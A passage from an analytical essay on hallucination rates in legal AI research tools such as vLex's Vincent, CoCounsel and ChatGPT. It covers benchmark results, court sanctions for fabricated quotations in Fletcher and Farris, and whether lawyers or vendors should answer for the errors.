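These rates are more than ten times the 1.2% in the student trial, mostly because the two studies measured different things. The Stanford team graded raw answers to queries partly designed to be difficult, and failed any answer that contained a false statement. The trial counted hallucinations that remained in the work students handed in. Vincent had the same basic design as the three tools the Stanford team tested and probably made the same kinds of errors in 2024, but neither study reports an error rate for Vincent's raw answers.

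LexisNexis (2024) objected that the researchers could not make a true head-to-head comparison, because Thomson Reuters had split its AI research between two products and had not released the Westlaw one to law schools. But it still repeated the finding that Ask Practical Law AI, when it did respond, hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. That comparison is a bit unfair to Thomson Reuters, because Ask Practical Law AI searched only guides written by the company's own lawyers and so lacked material for many of the queries. By 2026 the study's age was the more important objection. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised caution because the study appeared to cover older versions of the products.

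### Legal research tools against ChatGPT

Vals published its separate test of legal research in October 2025. It is the closest thing to a direct test of Walters's thesis, but it doesn't include Vincent because vLex, which had agreed to take part, withdrew before publication. A spokesperson told LawSites that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part either.

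vLex's reason for withdrawing has some merit, because Vals submitted each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up, and did not use any product's special workflows. But the legal tools that stayed in the test worked under the same conditions, and Vincent was built to answer research questions with citations. The withdrawal doesn't prove that Vincent did badly, but it left customers without a Vincent score to compare with ChatGPT's.

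Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared the three remaining legal tools, from the startups Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and a lawyer baseline on 200 questions about US law. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness (whether an answer cited relevant sources that were still good law) for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

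The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT's score, while the lawyers scored 71%. The legal tools averaged 76% on authoritativeness, and ChatGPT scored 70%. Vals concluded that access to a proprietary database makes a product different, even if most of the material in the database is public.

This supports a narrower version of Walters's argument. A legal database helped the tools find better authority, which matters a great deal to someone who has to cite it, but it did not make their answers more accurate. The advantage also went to young companies. Counsel Stack, founded in 2023, had the highest score on every criterion, so a company evidently did not need to spend 25 years building a library to outperform ChatGPT. The older publishers might have done better still, but they did not take part. Even the law firms' sample model answers linked to free sites such as Justia,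 the kind of public collection Walters had found inadequate that March.

ChatGPT did better than the legal tools on some questions and worse on others. The legal tools found the current limits on campaign contributions, but ChatGPT did not. When Vals asked which states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance, ChatGPT identified two of the three, though it cited only an article, and the legal tools did worse. All of the AI products struggled with a California question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker." Some answered it as a real estate question. The lawyers recognized the language of securities law and got full marks.

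ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the benchmark compared two kinds of search. Unlike the Stanford study, it did not test a model that answered without searching.

Rayan Krishnan of Vals told Artificial Lawyer in *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* that the gap in sources might keep narrowing as general-purpose models improve. Tara Waters, who worked on the study, thought AI companies might find it easy to fix, but said she could be underestimating the difficulty. She also noted that the benchmark had no questions about preparing research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

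## Errors in court filings and who answers for them

Court records show what happens when AI errors reach a judge, but they seldom show which tool made the errors. One prominent decision mentions vLex, but people can easily read too much into it.

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) was decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A trial judge had ordered a Texas lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees over a poorly investigated lawsuit. The appeals court threw out that order in January 2026, but the reply brief, signed by the lawyer's colleague Heather Hersh, contained so many false statements that the judges made her explain it. In the *Fletcher* decision, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misrepresentations, and fined Hersh $2,500.

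None of the 21 items was an invented case. Sixteen were false quotations, of which Hersh attributed 15 to real decisions and one to an opponent's brief. Four others misdescribed real decisions. For example, Hersh wrote that the court had reversed a sanction in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, when the court had affirmed it. The last item was a false statement that an opponent had never served a particular motion.

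Hersh first told the judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases." When they asked which ones, she named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex. Elrod did not believe that the first four had produced the false quotations. Elrod called Casetext and vLex "generative AI products" but did not find that either had produced the errors. She wrote only that Hersh's answers were misleading "to the extent" that those two products had produced them. The opinion does not mention Vincent.

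The court did not find that vLex caused the errors in *Fletcher*. Ruling out the four free sites doesn't establish that it did, because the list came from Hersh, whose explanations the judges found evasive, and she may have used a chatbot that she never named. A lawyer can also read cases on vLex without using Vincent.

### Farris and the tool from a trusted provider

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer admitted which tool he had used. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with 40 years in practice and no disciplinary record, was John Farris's court-appointed lawyer in an appeal against a sentence increase for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant tied to Westlaw, and had it write a first draft. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft and later produced the reply brief the same way.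 The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results."

The briefs contained three nonexistent quotations, one of which Howe attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two real Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. He also misdescribed both decisions. His brief said the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did throw out an increase, but only because of a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, though the defendant had conceded doing so.

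The Sixth Circuit judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges accepted that Howe had been candid, but held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. They warned that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers," and cited the Stanford study of Lexis and Westlaw tools.

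*Farris* is better evidence than *Fletcher* on whether a connection to a legal database keeps false law out of a brief, because CoCounsel is connected to Westlaw much as Vincent is to the vLex library. But the case involved one lawyer using a competitor's product, and the judges did not say whether CoCounsel had searched Westlaw for these drafts or worked mainly from the uploaded documents. Howe also used legal-specific AI without verifying its output. *AI Horror Stories (And How to Avoid Your Own)*, a vLex marketing piece about lawyers who used general-purpose tools, called for both, describing such disasters as "preventable with legal-specific AI and proper verification."

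### Why a working link misses these errors

Elrod remarked that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. A link to *Washington* in Howe's brief would have opened a real case, as the *Rimstat* citation in *Mata* did, and *Washington* does concern the sentencing rule he was writing about. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotation, but Howe would have had to read the decision to discover that the court had upheld the increase.

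After opponents complained about fabricated quotations in a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. An automatic quotation check would not have flagged the new version.

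False law can also get into legal databases. When Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order. Westlaw and Lexis at first included its full text and linked the citations in it, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI errors, and Westlaw on 797. *Fletcher* contains a table of 16 false quotations, so a tool that searches primary law could retrieve one of them from a real opinion. Whether the tool then repeats the quotation as law depends on how well the publisher has labeled the passage and whether the model takes the label into account.

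### What Charlotin's database can show

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases from around the world when Robert wrote about it on November 23, 2026. In June, UNC Law Library reported that about 60% of the cases in the United States involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers.

Elrod wrote in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better." Charlotin's quarterly count has since fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, which was then little more than half over. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. His explanation is plausible, but the count would also fall if invented cases were replaced by subtler errors that fewer judges notice.

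The database can't provide an error rate for Vincent or any other product, partly because most entries don't identify the tool. Charlotin listed 50 decisions dated from November 4 to 18, 2025. Two name ChatGPT, and in the other 48 the tool is unidentified or the use of AI is only implied. None names Vincent, but with so many tools unknown, this is hardly evidence that Vincent caused no errors. The legal AI vendor Vaquill also found that the tool is usually unknown in Charlotin's data, that ChatGPT is named most often, and that products sold to lawyers also appear.

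Even AI's involvement is sometimes doubtful. One of the 50 entries concerns lawyers for Liberty Mutual, an insurer, but the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors. Another entry concerns a lawyer who found relevant cases and then asked ChatGPT to pick out the favorable arguments in them. The resulting filing contained three invented cases and misrepresented two others, so starting with real cases did not prevent the errors.

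Of the 50 entries, 31 include a false quotation or a misrepresented source, which gives Elrod's remark some support. But 41 include something invented outright, usually a case, so fake cases were still appearing in late 2025. Fake cases are also easier to catch than misquoted or misrepresented sources, which probably inflates their share.

The database also doesn't show how many times people used each tool. If one product led to 100 court cases in a million uses and another led to 5 in 10,000, the first would appear in the database 20 times as often, but its rate would be 0.01%, against 0.05% for the second. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people who got caught were most often using chatbots. Without usage counts, that finding fits both Walters's view that they chose the wrong tool and the simpler explanation that far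 more people use chatbots, especially people who can't afford a lawyer or a legal database.

Finally, the database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about, and nobody knows how many others go unnoticed. An opponent with little money may not check the citations, and a busy judge may ignore a bad one.

### Walters on the duty to supervise

Well before ChatGPT existed, Walters (2019) argued in *The Model Rules of Autonomous Conduct* that lawyers answer for their software. Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states use as the basis for their codes of legal ethics, requires a lawyer who supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other follows the rules. Walters extended this duty to AI. The rule does not mention software, but he thought the same reasoning applied, because a court that received a false statement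 would not care whether an associate or a machine had drafted it.

Walters still held this view in 2023, when he reprinted the article as *Now and Into the Future*, his materials for a Wisconsin lawyers' conference. That year he also told Legal Talk Network that "the buck stops with you," as it would if a first-year associate had done the work, and added that better tools would not change that duty.

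The best argument for his position is that the lawyer is the last person who can stop the error before it does harm. The lawyer knows the case, chooses what to file and can usually read the cited decision in a few minutes. The client hired the lawyer, and the court can discipline the lawyer directly. A single rule for every tool also means judges don't have to find out which chatbot wrote which sentence. The Fifth Circuit could not do that in *Fletcher* even after two rounds of questions.

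American courts have largely taken this approach. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided its existing rules were enough. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

The 2019 article also contains a formula that helps show how much checking the duty requires. Let *p* be the probability that a precaution makes a difference, *d* the money at stake in that difference and *m* the cost of the precaution. Walters suggested that a lawyer who skips the precaution breaches the duty of competence if

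*pd* > *m*

He used this to argue that lawyers may have a duty to adopt AI, but it applies equally to checking what the AI writes. Suppose that one citation in 100 is wrong and that the only cost of an error is a fine like Hersh's $2,500. Checking a citation is then worth $25, or five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If the error could also lose the client a $100,000 claim, checking is worth $1,025, or more than three hours. Fines of this size are therefore a weak incentive to read cases closely, and the client's potential loss is a better reason to do so.

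Walters saw a problem with his own analogy. A partner can question an associate about a memo, but a law firm can't inspect the code of all its software. He proposed a safe harbor that would protect lawyers from liability if they used software certified as accurate, and suggested that malpractice insurers might set up a group to test the software. No such certification existed at the time. He also wanted AI tools to show what data they had relied on, because lawyers can't supervise a "black box." His later "glass box" slogan for Vincent addresses that concern, at least for the sources.

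The safe harbor would not have helped Howe, since the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers have a duty to verify whatever tool they use. Certification also depends on vendors agreeing to independent tests and allowing the results to be published, and vLex withdrew from the Vals test of legal research before publication. Walters also had a commercial interest in a rule that holds the lawyer responsible, because he ran a company that sold research software when he wrote the article.

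### The case for making vendors pay

In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) object that in *Farris*, Howe lost his fee and Farris lost his lawyer, while no one brought Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, into any proceeding. They propose making vendors liable for such errors under product liability law, and they predict a verdict on similar facts within five years.

They mainly argue that the design itself is defective. In their view, a vendor that chooses a text generator with random variation for high-stakes legal research should be strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, if a feasible alternative would fabricate nothing. They also argue that a vendor's advertising creates a warranty that the small print can't cancel, and that a vendor that knows its tool's error rate and still markets it as reliable has failed to warn its customers. A lawyer's failure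 to check would reduce what the vendor owes but not eliminate it.

The strongest argument for making vendors share responsibility for errors is that a vendor can measure its error rate across thousands of questions, while a lawyer sees only a handful of answers. The vendor can also fix a fault once for every customer. If lawyers bear all the consequences of errors, vendors have less reason to spend money preventing them.

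The design theory works better for some errors than for others. A tool could feasibly check each quotation against its source and omit any that don't match, which would have stopped the two false quotations from cases in *Farris*. But no known design can write a memo and guarantee that it never misreads a holding. A court might well consider an ordinary search engine, which fabricates nothing but doesn't write memos, a different product rather than an alternative design. Also, most losses from a bad brief are financial, and product liability law deals mainly with injuries and damaged property, usually leaving purely financial losses to contract law.

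Warranty is therefore the more promising theory, and a vendor's claims should matter to it. A firm that bought Vincent in late 2023 because vLex promised "no hallucinations" would have a better complaint about a misstated holding than one that bought it after vLex switched to "trust but verify." vLex's old web page promised that only real cases would appear, which would cover an invented case but not an error like Howe's. Clio's current phrase, "court-ready answers," is riskier for the company because a customer could reasonably take it to mean that the answers need no checking. Clio could reply that it tells lawyers on its website to verify answers, and a court would have to decide which message the customer relied on.

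Walters is partly answering a different question from Austin Litle and colleagues. Rule 5.1 is about whom a court or bar association should discipline, and that should remain the lawyer, who signed the brief and could have read the cases. Product liability and warranty are about who should pay for the damage. A client who loses a claim because of a false citation could recover from the lawyer, who could then seek a share from a vendor that had promised no false citations. The lawyer would still be responsible for reading the cited case, even if the vendor had to pay that share.
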